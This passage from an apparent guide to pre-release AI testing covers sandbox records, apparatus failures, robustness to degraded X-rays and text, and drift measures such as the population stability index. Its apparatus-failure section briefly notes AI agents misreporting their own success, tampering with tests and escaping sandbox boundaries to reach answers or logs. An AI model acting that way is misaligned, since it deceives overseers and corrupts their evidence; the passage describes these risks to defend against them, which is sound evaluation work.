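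Computing resources also belong on the list. *Position* cites an analysis by the company AI21 of more than 200,000 runs, in which container resources and random seeds noticeably changed pass rates for the same model and harness. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, therefore states that each task had 2 processors and 8 GB of memory, rising to 32 processors and 48 GB for one demanding benchmark. Rerunning that benchmark with the smaller allocation might produce failures that had little to do with the model.

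A seed is the number that starts a random generator, and the same seed produces the same sequence. In the X-ray stress tests, it could determine which pixels receive noise. Fixing the seed makes a run easier to repeat, but the result then depends on one arbitrary pattern of noise, so the group should choose several seeds in advance and use the same ones for the candidate and the incumbent. Fixing the seeds doesn't remove all variation. Jarmak cites a study of 60,000 agent runs by Bjarnason and colleagues (2026), in which scores had a standard deviation above 1.5 percentage points even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

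Each candidate also needs a clean environment, which testers build from a known snapshot and discard afterwards. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for agents, uses a temporary container for each test. The container keeps its contents between sessions of the same task but doesn't share them with other tests. Without this separation, the incumbent might leave prepared images on the disk, and a candidate that reused them would look faster than it is.

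Giving the candidate and the incumbent the same inputs and evaluator is harder than it sounds, because inputs or evaluators with the same label can still differ. In one experiment Jarmak planned, one system would have received an altered version of a software project while the other received the original. The comparison was invalid even though the task had the same name in both cases. The X-ray test would have the same fault if the archive compressed images for only one model.

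Keeping complete records starts with defining a finished run. Jarmak's example specifies the command, the files it must produce, a 12-minute limit and no network access. Requiring the files matters because a testing program can report success even when it found no tests to run. For the X-ray candidate, every image on the list should appear in the log exactly once, with either a score or an error.

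An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for such records. Jarmak cites a study by Mehta (2026) in which one model submitted an answer in every trial but solved only 44% of the tasks. *AgentCanary* instead records which programs an agent started, which files it changed and which connections it opened. If the booking agent reports that it has moved an appointment, the tester should check the calendar to confirm the change.

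Sometimes a sandbox failure, such as a missing evaluator or lost files, prevents a proper test of the model. Under Jarmak's rule, such a failure blocks release but doesn't count against the model. The run gets the status "indeterminate", and the team may repeat it.

The team has to count the cases the sandbox fails to process, because these failures may not be random. Suppose a hospital supplies 200 urgent X-rays and the sandbox runs out of memory on 20 unusually large ones. The candidate model flags 162 of the other 180, a sensitivity of 0.90. If it would have flagged only 10 of the missing 20, its sensitivity on the full set would be 172/200, or 0.86, below the required 0.87.

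Repeating runs gives a bad candidate more chances to pass by luck. If its chance is 10% per run, allowing up to five runs raises the chance of at least one pass to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). A rerun is legitimate when the sandbox failed and the candidate and evaluator stay the same, and the record should show every attempt. Such failures are common enough to matter. Ge and Zhang (2026) studied automated software builds in 1,960 open-source projects. Developers reran only 3.2% of builds, but about two thirds of those gave a different result on unchanged code. Developers presumably reran builds they already distrusted, so the rate for all builds would be lower.

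Like a repaired candidate, a version that has already passed needs a new run if a developer changes even one line afterwards.

### When the apparatus fails

Singh and colleagues distinguish between failures of the sandbox itself that let harm escape and those that put false evidence in the record. The false evidence may go unnoticed because the test appears to have gone normally.

Wrong timing is a common reason sandbox results mislead. A simulator that advances in fixed steps can hide missed deadlines, and an average delay can hide occasional long ones. The X-ray candidate might flag every urgent image correctly on a fast test computer but take 20 minutes on a busy hospital machine, by which time a radiologist might already have read the image. The log would show perfect sensitivity even though the flags came too late to help. The group needs to measure the delay on the hospital's own machines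 under a normal load and report the slowest cases as well as the average.

Leaked test data also inflates scores. The leak can be as simple as a folder name that contains the word "urgent". To prevent leaks, *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, has the model build its agent in an environment that contains none of the records used for scoring. The testers then save its files, halt its container and dismantle the building environment. They start the environment that holds the full data only after that, so the model is no longer running when the test material appears.

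A corrupted evaluator gives wrong scores even when the data are sound. The cause is often an accident, such as a wrong answer in the scoring file or an evaluator connected to an old version of the model. Circular scoring is harder to spot. Jarmak warns against grading a system with answers it helped to produce. If radiologists had labelled only the X-rays that the incumbent flagged, and the archive recorded all the others as non-urgent, the incumbent's misses would be scored as correct, and a candidate that caught them would lose marks.

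Deliberate tampering by an insider or the system under test is also possible. Jarmak therefore separates three powers: the agent proposes a result, a sandbox controller runs the test, and a release controller acts on the outcome. The weakest-link rule also offers some protection, because forging one kind of record doesn't raise the overall grade while another necessary kind is still Weak.

Testers can look for these faults by attacking their own test setup. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes an evaluation kit for small coding agents. The kit's makers attacked it and published the attacks that their test runner missed. Other users can see from these misses which results to distrust, which they could not learn from a statement that the kit passed its security tests. The kit also checks that the software running the model agrees with the scorer down to individual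 tokens, the small units of text that a model processes.

Finally, the boundary may fail, as capable AI agents have sometimes acted outside the limits of a test. The controls Singh and colleagues list for this case include stopping the job, cancelling its credentials and rebuilding the environment from a clean copy. The group running the test should also discard the run's scores unless it can show that the evidence is intact, because a candidate that got past the boundary might also have reached the answers or the log.

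## Testing with noisy and degraded inputs

Once the sandbox works, the hospital group can run the candidate on ordinary X-rays and then on damaged copies of them. It needs the damaged copies because test sets are often cleaner than the images hospitals handle in practice. *An open source convolutional neural network to detect and localize distal radius* describes a wrist-fracture detector whose developers left out every image with artefacts, noise or poor exposure, which they list among the study's limitations. Their results can't show how the detector would handle such images, which a hospital would still have to read.

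### Choosing what to damage and how

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) set the pattern for such tests with ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, snow and JPEG compression, to photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Snow is irrelevant to hospital X-rays, so the group has to draw up its own list by following an X-ray from the patient to the model and noting what could degrade it on the way.

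The right kind of noise to test with depends on the imaging device. *RobustMedSAM* (2026) pairs ultrasound with speckle and X-rays with Poisson noise, the graininess that appears when few X-rays reach the detector. A lower radiation dose means more noise, as *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence* explains, so a hospital that cuts its dose to protect patients also gives the model grainier images. A general-purpose test suite can miss the worst problems. In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models that outline organs and lesions and found that 9 of the 15 most damaging corruptions were specific to medical imaging.

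The table lists some degradations for the X-ray candidate and for the booking agent.

| Degradation | Possible cause | How testers can reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A low X-ray dose | Add the graininess expected at that dose |
| Motion blur | The patient moves during the exposure | Smear the image in one direction |
| Compression | Software shrinks files for storage | Save the image at several JPEG quality settings |
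| Low resolution | Someone sends a screenshot | Open the image in a viewer and capture the screen |
| Misspelt or reworded request | A patient types in a hurry | Add typos, or have another model reword the email |
| Missing fields | The calendar returns only some of its entries | Delete entries from the reply |
| Delayed messages | The calendar server is busy | Hold back the reply |

For an agent, the last two rows may matter most. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) compares noise from users with noise from tools, such as failed calls and partial results. Models from every family tested were more sensitive to tool noise. The difference may partly come from the simulated users, which are hard to control. Still, a team that tested the booking agent only on misspelt emails would not find out how it handles failed calls or partial results.

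Pandey (2026), in *Your ML model passed every test*, recommends adding a few hundred deliberately difficult test cases, chosen by people who know where the system breaks, and turning every later incident into a new case. This is a practitioner's advice rather than an experimental finding, but it is an easy way to catch a known fault if it recurs.

Degradations also combine. The seven in the table, at five levels each, give 1,050 ordered pairs, too many to test. The group could test pairs that occur together, such as noise and motion blur from a portable machine. Under the scheme of Singh and colleagues, the group would record untested combinations as residual risk.

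### Setting the severity levels

Each degradation needs several levels, because slight blur may do no harm while heavy blur makes the image useless. ImageNet-C uses five levels. Testers have to set the levels, like the thresholds, before they score any model.

One way to set severity levels is to measure how much each setting changes the image. A common measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local structure and equals 1 for identical images. Cui and colleagues defined level 1 as an SSIM of 0.90 to 0.98 and level 5 as 0.50 to 0.59, then had a program search for settings that produced those values. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) describes a similar calibration, which used 500 images per data set and also required each step up in severity to make the images less like the originals.

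Image similarity is only a rough guide to how hard an image is for a model. Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture*, tested a model that detects fractures in the scaphoid, a small wrist bone. At one blur setting and one noise setting, the images had almost the same similarity score (SSIM), 0.88 and 0.89, but accuracy was 72.5% with the blur and 84.2% with the noise. "Level 3 blur" and "level 3 noise" may therefore not be equally hard, so a team can't conclude from results at the same level that its model handles noise better than blur.

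The top level also depends on the test's purpose. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), a research benchmark, made its hardest level so severe that either people or a current vision model could only guess. That leaves room for future models to improve, but a release gate with such a level would block every model. The hospital group would do better to measure blur in its own archive and set the top level near the worst that radiologists still accept for reading.

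### Checking that the right answer survives

If noise has erased a fracture from an image, even a better model could not detect it. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the fifth level of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object in the photograph. Small findings disappear first. In *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection*, sensor noise reduced a retinal model's AUC to 0.539 on one data set, which is close to guessing. Noise can hide the smallest lesions, so the score alone doesn't show how much of the poor result was due to the model and how much was due to lesions that were no longer visible.

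For the X-ray test, a radiologist can read a sample of the degraded copies without seeing the originals. If the radiologist can no longer find the urgent condition at some level of degradation, the group should leave that level out of the sensitivity score. It may still want to test whether the model reports such images as unreadable.

For text, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as harmless if it preserves the expected answer and all the information needed to reach it. A language model judged 100 examples for each pairing of benchmark and change, and three experts also checked samples of the riskiest changes, such as deleted words. All the crucial information remained in 99.8% of the judged cases. For a smaller test in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a model reworded 285 prompts under instructions to keep every object, number and option.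 The final comparison used only 262 of the reworded prompts, each matched with its original.

Missing fields are different because they often change the right answer. If an email no longer contains a date, the booking agent should ask for one. If the scoring file still lists a booking as the correct answer, the agent would get credit for guessing the date.

### The corruption error

To give both models the same damaged files, as in *A multi-class fundus disease classification framework based on self-supervised contrastive learning*, testers can create the files once and store them in a lossless format. ImageNet-C uses lightly compressed JPEGs, so its "noise" images also contain some compression damage.

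Hendrycks and Dietterich summarise the results for each corruption *c* with the corruption error:

CE(c) = sum of the candidate's error rates over the five levels ÷ sum of the baseline's error rates over the same levels

A value below 1 means the candidate makes fewer errors than the baseline. The average of these values over all corruptions is the mean corruption error. Their baseline was AlexNet, an early image classifier, but they note that any baseline will do, and for an update the incumbent is the natural choice.

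Suppose the X-ray models miss these percentages of urgent cases under blur:

| Blur level | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | 23 |
| 5 | 28 | 34 |
| Sum of levels 1 to 5 | 85 | 91 |

The corruption error is 91/85 = 1.07. The candidate is better on clean and mildly blurred images but worse on heavily blurred ones, so testing only on clean images would have made it look like the better model.

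Such crossings happen in practice. *A mixture of experts (MoE) model to improve AI-based computational pathology prediction* compares models trained on sharp and on blurred tissue images. When tested on sharp images, the model trained on sharp images had an AUC of 0.887, while one trained on fairly heavily blurred images had an AUC of 0.682. At moderate to high levels of blur, the models trained on heavily blurred images did better.

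A second measure, the relative corruption error, subtracts each model's clean error from its error at every level before dividing. The candidate scores (91 − 5 × 8)/(85 − 5 × 10) = 51/35, or 1.46, because its error starts lower but rises much faster. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a smaller effect of this kind in ResNet-50, a later and more accurate classifier than AlexNet. Its mean corruption error was 0.77, but its relative score was 1.05. It made fewer errors on damaged images mostly because it was more accurate overall.

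### Results from recent tests

Lin and colleagues tested their fracture model on 640 wrist X-rays, using 44 sets of images, one clean and the rest altered. Accuracy was 92.0% on the clean images and 72.0% under the heaviest blur. The type of error also depended on the alteration. With the strongest grey noise, accuracy was 77.3% and the model still found 88% of fractures, so most of its errors were false alarms. With the strongest contrast enhancement, accuracy was 77.0%, but the model found only 54% of fractures, missing about 136 of roughly 295, compared with 26 on clean images. Contrast enhancement is supposed to make X-rays easier for people to read, so a hospital might switch it on without considering it a form of image degradation.

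In tests by Cui and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-flash had the best score on clean medical images but lost the most under perturbation. It answered 67.0% of questions about the clean images correctly, then dropped 36.1 points. GPT-4o-mini started at 50.0% but dropped only about 6 points, so it finished well ahead. Both are older models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the same reversal could happen with any pair.

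Language models have similar trouble with wording and formatting. Romanou and colleagues altered questions from eight benchmarks by adding typos, stray punctuation, extra context or new wording. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful word-level change lowered GPT-5's average score by 9.3 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.5. Rewording lowered their scores by 5.7 and 0.4 points, respectively. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better at its normal settings. But with step-by-step reasoning, Claude's average loss from three of the worst changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

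In Brittlebench, a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six openly available models in 63% of cases. Some of that may be chance, since Romanou and colleagues ran each condition only once and closely matched models can swap places on a rerun. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also reports lower accuracy for most models after rewording, but rankings that stayed largely the same. The type of change may explain part of the difference, since quotation marks and line breaks around the prompt disturbed the Brittlebench rankings most. A team that compares a candidate and an incumbent in only one prompt format could be measuring which model handles that format better.

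### Floors, losses, averages and worst cases

A gate can set either a minimum score under noise or a maximum drop from the score on clean inputs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) describe one model whose score falls from 0.80 to 0.75 on harder data and another whose score falls from 0.90 to 0.76. They call the first more robust because its score drops less. But a hospital should prefer the second, which scores slightly higher on the harder data and much higher on the easier data. The score under noise therefore matters more for release, although the drop is useful to developers looking for a weakness.

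The group's profile already requires a sensitivity of at least 0.80 at every preset level, so a model may miss at most 20% of positive cases. In the blur example, the candidate fails at levels 4 and 5. The incumbent barely passes at level 4 and fails at level 5, so blocking the candidate would still leave an inadequate model in use. The group could send heavily blurred X-rays straight to a radiologist while the incumbent stays in use.

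The corruption error gives all five levels equal weight, but heavy blur may be rare, and weighting the levels by how often they occur can reverse the result. If 50%, 25%, 15%, 7% and 3% of blurred urgent X-rays fall at levels 1 to 5, the incumbent misses 12.5% of them and the candidate misses 11.6%. This weighted average may be a fair summary for the whole group but a poor one for an intensive-care ward where most X-rays come from portable machines.

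Averaging over corruptions also hides problems. If the candidate scored 1.07 on blur, 0.85 on noise and 0.96 on compression, its mean corruption error would be 0.96, which would hide the worse result on blur. In *LXNet*, a comparison of chest X-ray models, one model was robust to moderate blur but more sensitive to strong noise, while ResNet50V2 showed the opposite pattern. The group should report results for every corruption and level, apply the floor to each, and use the average only as a summary.

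### Whether artificial damage predicts real damage

Software-made blur may not resemble real blur. Taori and colleagues compared 204 image classifiers and found a correlation of only 0.24 between robustness to artificial corruptions and robustness on a newly collected set of photographs. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) found a much higher correlation, 0.759, between models' average scores on artificially damaged street scenes and their scores on scenes filmed in real adverse conditions.

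These results conflict less than they seem to, because Taori and colleagues removed the effect of clean accuracy, while Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores. A model that is better at everything will have high raw scores on both kinds of image. The new photographs in the first study were also ordinary pictures, not noisy ones. The low correlation is a good reason not to treat a blur score as a measure of general robustness, but it provides little evidence about whether artificial blur predicts the effect of real blur.

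The second study's results for each condition are more relevant. The correlation was 0.867 for snow, but 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes. Testers therefore need to check each artificial corruption against the real condition it imitates. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) makes a similar point and offers a method for selecting corruptions that predict natural ones better than the standard sets do.

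Li and colleagues point out that models trained on images from the web have already been exposed to blur and compression, so a good score on ImageNet-C may not carry over to unfamiliar damage. That exposure is useful if the hospital mostly expects blur. But Hendrycks and Dietterich advise against training on the test corruptions, and they supply four extra ones for use during development. The group could likewise keep a few corruption types secret from the developers.

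Recorded noise is real, so testers don't have to ask whether it is realistic. But a blurred X-ray from the archive usually has no sharp copy to compare it with, so they can't tell whether the model failed because of the blur or because the case was hard. Testers can instead make degraded copies of existing images. *Predicting the quality of digital mammography from the perspective of detectability* describes adding noise to real mammograms to imitate 75% of the normal exposure. Lin and colleagues took screenshots of their X-rays in ordinary viewing programs, which cut accuracy from 92.0% to between 78.1% and 86.3%. Hospitals also repeat some X-rays because the patient moved. If the archive keeps the rejected image, testers have a real blurred image and a sharp one of the same patient, taken minutes apart. They can then check whether their artificial blur causes the same mistakes as the real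 blur.

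## Testing with drifted data

A model can fail on clear images if the patients, the scanners or the meaning of "urgent" have changed since its developers collected their data. Such changes are called drift. Testers can look for the effects of drift before release by running the model on data that differ from its training data in a known way.

### Three kinds of drift

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) classifies drift by which part of the data's probability distribution changes. In the table, X is the input (an X-ray) and Y is the correct answer ("urgent" or "not urgent"). The X-ray examples are invented.

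| Kind | What changes | X-ray example | Can testers simulate it without new labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift | P(X), the mix of inputs | A hospital buys portable machines, so more patients have their X-rays lying down | Yes, if the archive already contains such images |
| Prevalence drift | P(Y), how common each answer is | A new clinic sends in many healthy people for routine checks | Yes |
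| Concept drift | P(Y given X), the correct answer for a given input | New guidelines no longer treat small pneumothoraces as urgent | No |

Input drift and prevalence drift change only the mixture of cases, so testers can simulate them by mixing labelled X-rays in new proportions. Concept drift changes the correct answers, so testers can't simulate it with the old labels. They can relabel the archive according to a rule they expect in the future, but then they are testing the model against their own guess.

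Concept drift can make a model worse than guessing. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* reports that models trained on an early phase of calls had an AUC of 0.32 to 0.38 on a later phase, which means they tended to give higher risk scores to the callers who stayed on the line. Staffing and skills had changed between the two phases, and the relation between the inputs and the outcome had changed with them. Testing the models on reshuffled early calls could not have revealed this problem. Models trained on data from after the changes had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.77.

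Sadeghian and colleagues treat data corruption separately. If a software fault reverses black and white in every image, the inputs change, but the relation the model should learn stays the same. The right response is to fix the software, because a model retrained on the faulty images would learn the fault.

### How prevalence changes the alarms

Prevalence drift can make a model much less useful even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Here is what happens to 1,000 X-rays at a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85:

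| | 10% urgent | 2% urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent X-rays | 100 | 20 |
| Correct flags (90% of urgent) | 90 | 18 |
| Non-urgent X-rays | 900 | 980 |
| False flags (15% of non-urgent) | 135 | 147 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 90/225 = 40% | 18/165 = 11% |

With sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and prevalence p, the general formula is

share of correct flags = Se × p ÷ [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)]

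A gate that checked only sensitivity and specificity would give the same result in both columns. But radiologists may start ignoring the flags once they find that eight or nine in ten are false.

Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested one product at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. Across the hospitals, the share of patients with a visible lung nodule or mass ranged from 4.0% to 18.8%, and the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 13% to 69%. Calculating the share of correct alarms from each hospital's prevalence and the product's overall sensitivity and specificity gives a range of only about 23% to 62%, so prevalence explains much of the spread but not all. Sensitivity also varied between hospitals, from 58% to 83%, although two of them had only 8 and 12 positive cases.

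The formula assumes that urgent cases look the same at every prevalence. However, if a hospital has fewer urgent cases, those cases may also be milder and harder to detect. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) includes this caveat about its own calculation, in which the share of correct biopsy recommendations rises from 29% at a cancer prevalence of 5% to 95% at 70%.

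### Producing drift in the sandbox

**Replaying later periods** means training a model on earlier data and testing it on what came next. The replay must hide any answer not yet known at the time. Dutta (2026), in *Train Often, Deploy Selectively*, did this for models that forecast cryptocurrency prices, and fixed the release rule on an earlier period before analysing the later weeks. Across 26 of those weeks, a new model's advantage in a one-week trial had a rank correlation of 0.52 with its advantage over the following three weeks. The two had the same sign 74% of the time, so the trial was a useful but imperfect guide.

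A replay usually tests the training method more than the candidate. If the hospital group trains a model on X-rays up to 2024 and tests it on those from 2025, the group learns how fast models built that way go out of date. The group may have trained the actual candidate on the 2025 images too, in which case it can't use them as certification data for that candidate.

**Holding out whole sites** shows what might happen at a new hospital. The group can train four models, each on three of its hospitals, and test each model on the one left out. It needs all four results because a model may transfer well from one hospital to another but not in reverse. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict deaths among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Models trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals,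 but those trained at community hospitals did not transfer well to academic ones.

**Reweighting the population** needs no new training. Testers weight each group of cases by its new share divided by its old share. Suppose the archive has 500 urgent X-rays, of which 400 come from fixed machines and 100 from portable ones, and the candidate's sensitivity is 0.93 on the fixed machines and 0.80 on the portable ones:

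- At the current mix: 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.904
- If 70% came from portable machines: 0.3 × 0.93 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.839

The second result is below the group's floor of 0.85. The 95% margin of error also grows, from about 2.5 percentage points to 5.5, because 100 portable X-rays now determine most of the score. Reweighting can't add information about cases that are scarce in the archive, and it can't help with a scanner that has no images there.

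Testers can reweight the outcomes in the same way. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to detect early cancerous changes in the oesophagus. The organisers kept all 23,176 normal test images and repeatedly drew enough abnormal ones to give 100 normal images for each abnormal one, which is roughly the ratio doctors meet in practice. One team's model had an average AUC of 0.946 in its own cross-validation but only 0.771 on a separate development set. When it was set to find 90% of abnormal images, only 1.1% of its alarms were correct, barely above the 1% expected from flagging images at random. The team attributed the fall in AUC to differences in imaging conditions and hospitals. Prevalence alone doesn't explain that fall, because AUC does not depend on prevalence.

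A single simulated shift in the data may be unrepresentative, so testers can try many. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) scored two text classifiers on 200 test sets with shifted proportions of each category. Under moderate shift, each classifier's results changed little compared with the gap between the two.

**Shifting samples week by week** is closer to how drift arrives in practice. In *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 machine-learning practitioners. Two described testing models on samples with "week-by-week" shifts before deployment. One of the two also started with a few popular regions, then moved on to a whole country and eventually a continent. A third practitioner filtered insurance cases by policy level, claimed amount and disease to find inputs the model couldn't handle.

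The X-ray group could score its certification images in weekly batches. If a hospital takes 1,400 X-rays a week and 10% are urgent, each batch has about 140 urgent cases, and chance alone can move the measured sensitivity by about 5 percentage points. So the group should look for a trend over several weeks rather than react to one bad batch.

### The population stability index

Banks have a particular reason to watch their inputs. As du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain, a bank that predicts whether customers will default within 12 months has to wait 12 months to find out if it was right. In the meantime it can check whether its customers still resemble those in the data used to build the model. The usual measure is the population stability index, or PSI. Analysts divide an input into bins and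 compare the share of cases in each bin:

PSI = sum over bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose 50% of the X-rays used to come from scanner A, 30% from B and 20% from C, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%:

- Scanner A: (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.022
- Scanner B: (0.30 − 0.30) × ln(0.30/0.30) = 0
- Scanner C: (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.041

The PSI is about 0.063. No bin can lower the total, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. If a bin is empty in one of the two periods, the PSI becomes infinite, so a completely new scanner needs its own check.

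By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change and 0.25 or more a substantial one. Du Pisanie and colleagues trace these cut-offs to Lewis, who wrote a textbook on credit scoring. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, instead calls any PSI above 0.2 a significant change.

Neither version takes account of the number of cases. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, writes that the cut-offs "have no asymptotic justification" and recommends a rule that Yurdakul and Naranjo derived. With n old cases, m new cases and r bins, the quantity

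n × m ÷ (n + m) × PSI

approximately follows a chi-square distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom if nothing has changed. For three bins, it exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. With 100 X-rays in each period, the scanner example gives 50 × 0.063 = 3.1, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each period it gives 31, which almost certainly isn't. The rule of thumb says "no substantial change" both times.

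Small samples also cause false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed, using the PSI with ten bins and an alarm level of 0.2. The PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150 cases, and on fewer than two with 200.

Very large samples have the opposite problem, because a statistical test will detect changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank with 100,000 customers in each period, whose share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test finds the change statistically significant, but few bankers would care about it. A sensible alarm should therefore go off only when a change is both larger than chance would produce and large enough to matter.

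Even with a well-chosen threshold, a PSI alarm shows only that the distribution of the inputs has changed. The formula includes neither the correct answers nor the model's predictions, so the index can rise because of an input the model hardly uses. It can also rise because of a change in how an input is measured. In another example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender checks everybody's credit record. Each customer then has one more recent enquiry, so the model rates them as riskier, although nobody's actual risk has changed.

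The PSI can also stay low while performance falls. In *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)*, a model's AUC dropped from 0.924 in cross-validation to 0.586 on the next year's cases. Only three of its inputs had a PSI above 0.20, but the prevalence of the resistant infections had fallen from 75.7% to 37.6%. The size of the AUC drop is uncertain because there were only 60 new cases.

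*Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* found no significant change in any input or in the outcome rate among 152 later patients, and the AUC held at 0.88. But the predicted risks were too high on average and too extreme. Either the relation between inputs and outcome had changed or the model had been overconfident from the start. The PSI would not have detected either problem.

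### Performance across time and sites

Models go out of date at very different rates. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained a separate model on each year of data from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on 2018 patients in Hong Kong. The AUCs for predicting death ranged only from 0.852 to 0.881, and the best model was trained on data from 2013, not 2017.

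A stable AUC can hide a serious problem, though. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built a model to predict which emergency patients will need a bed. They trained it on visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then replayed 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023.

| Measure | 2016–2017 | Average, 2018–2023 |
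|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.860 | 0.875 |
| Calibration error (gap between predicted and actual frequencies) | 0.012 | 0.047 |
| Error in beds needed per day | 0.035 | 7.42 |

The PSI for the patient's main complaint was above 0.25 in all but one quarter. Judged by that index alone, the model should have got worse, but its AUC improved. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so adding a few percentage points to everyone's predicted risk leaves it unchanged. But the hospital adds up those risks to plan its beds. With about 208 visits a day, a consistent error of 3.6 percentage points per patient makes the forecast wrong by more than seven beds.

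The same thing happens between sites when a model turns its scores into flags at a fixed cut-off. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two chest X-ray models on data from one US hospital and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. At Stanford, one model still ranked images well for oedema (fluid in the lungs) and for an enlarged heart, with AUCs above 0.82. But at the original cut-offs, its sensitivity fell from 0.424 to 0.008 for oedema (one of 121 cases flagged) and from 0.409 to 0.136 for an enlarged heart. Part of the difference may come from the labels, which were based on written reports at the first hospital and on panels of radiologists at the others.

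Models can also raise more false alarms on new data. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), models applied to a different data set typically kept a high sensitivity but lost specificity. A release test at a new site should therefore use the cut-off planned for that site and report sensitivity and specificity as well as AUC.

Models often perform worse at new sites. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, 81% of which did worse on outside data. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC. It is hard to predict which changes will reduce performance. Subasri and colleagues detected no shift when two Toronto hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a heart test. At another hospital, a change in the number of orders for two other blood tests did produce shifts, and the model's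 AUC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12.

### Setting the approved range and the alarm levels

The hospital group should vary each condition until the candidate fails, because a pass on one drifted data set doesn't show how much drift the candidate can handle. The group should then approve the release only for the range in which the candidate passes, and set alarms that go off before conditions leave that range.

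In the earlier example, the measured sensitivity stays above the 0.85 floor until portable machines supply about 62% of urgent X-rays. But the group's profile requires the whole 95% confidence interval to stay above the floor, and it does so only until portable machines supply about 36%. More test images from portable machines would narrow the interval and might extend the approved range.

For prevalence, suppose the radiologists want at least one flag in five to be correct. At a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, the formula gives a minimum prevalence of 4%. The group might record its limits like this, again with invented values:

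| Condition | Approved range | Alarm during use |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent share of X-rays | At least 4% | The model flags fewer than 20% of X-rays in a week |
| Portable share of urgent X-rays | Up to 35% | Portable machines take over 30% of all X-rays in a month |
| Scanner models | Those in the certification data | The first image from any other model |
| Meaning of "urgent" | The definition behind the test labels | Any change to the reading guidelines |

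The alarm on the share of flagged X-rays works without labels. The model flags 22.5% of X-rays when prevalence is 10%, and 18% when it is 4%. With 1,400 X-rays a week, an alarm set to trigger below 20% would go off by chance about once in 80 weeks at each hospital, and would catch a fall to 18% in about 97% of weeks. These figures assume that cases are independent, which they would not be in an outbreak. One day's 200 X-rays would be too few to tell the two rates apart.

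A long monitoring period can also hide a brief shift, so a hospital that checks only once a year could miss one that lasts only a month. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they looked at the pandemic period as a whole, but when they used 14-day windows, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

An alarm doesn't identify its cause. The share of flagged X-rays would also fall to 18% if prevalence stayed at 10% and the model's sensitivity halved to 0.45. The model would then miss more than half of the urgent cases, whereas after a drop in prevalence it works as before but has fewer of them to find. To tell the two causes apart, radiologists have to label a new sample that includes X-rays the model did not flag. The group should plan this work and decide who will do it before release, because without those labels it can't know whether to retrain the model, withdraw it or leave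 it alone.

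## Testing with adversarial inputs and looking for rare failures

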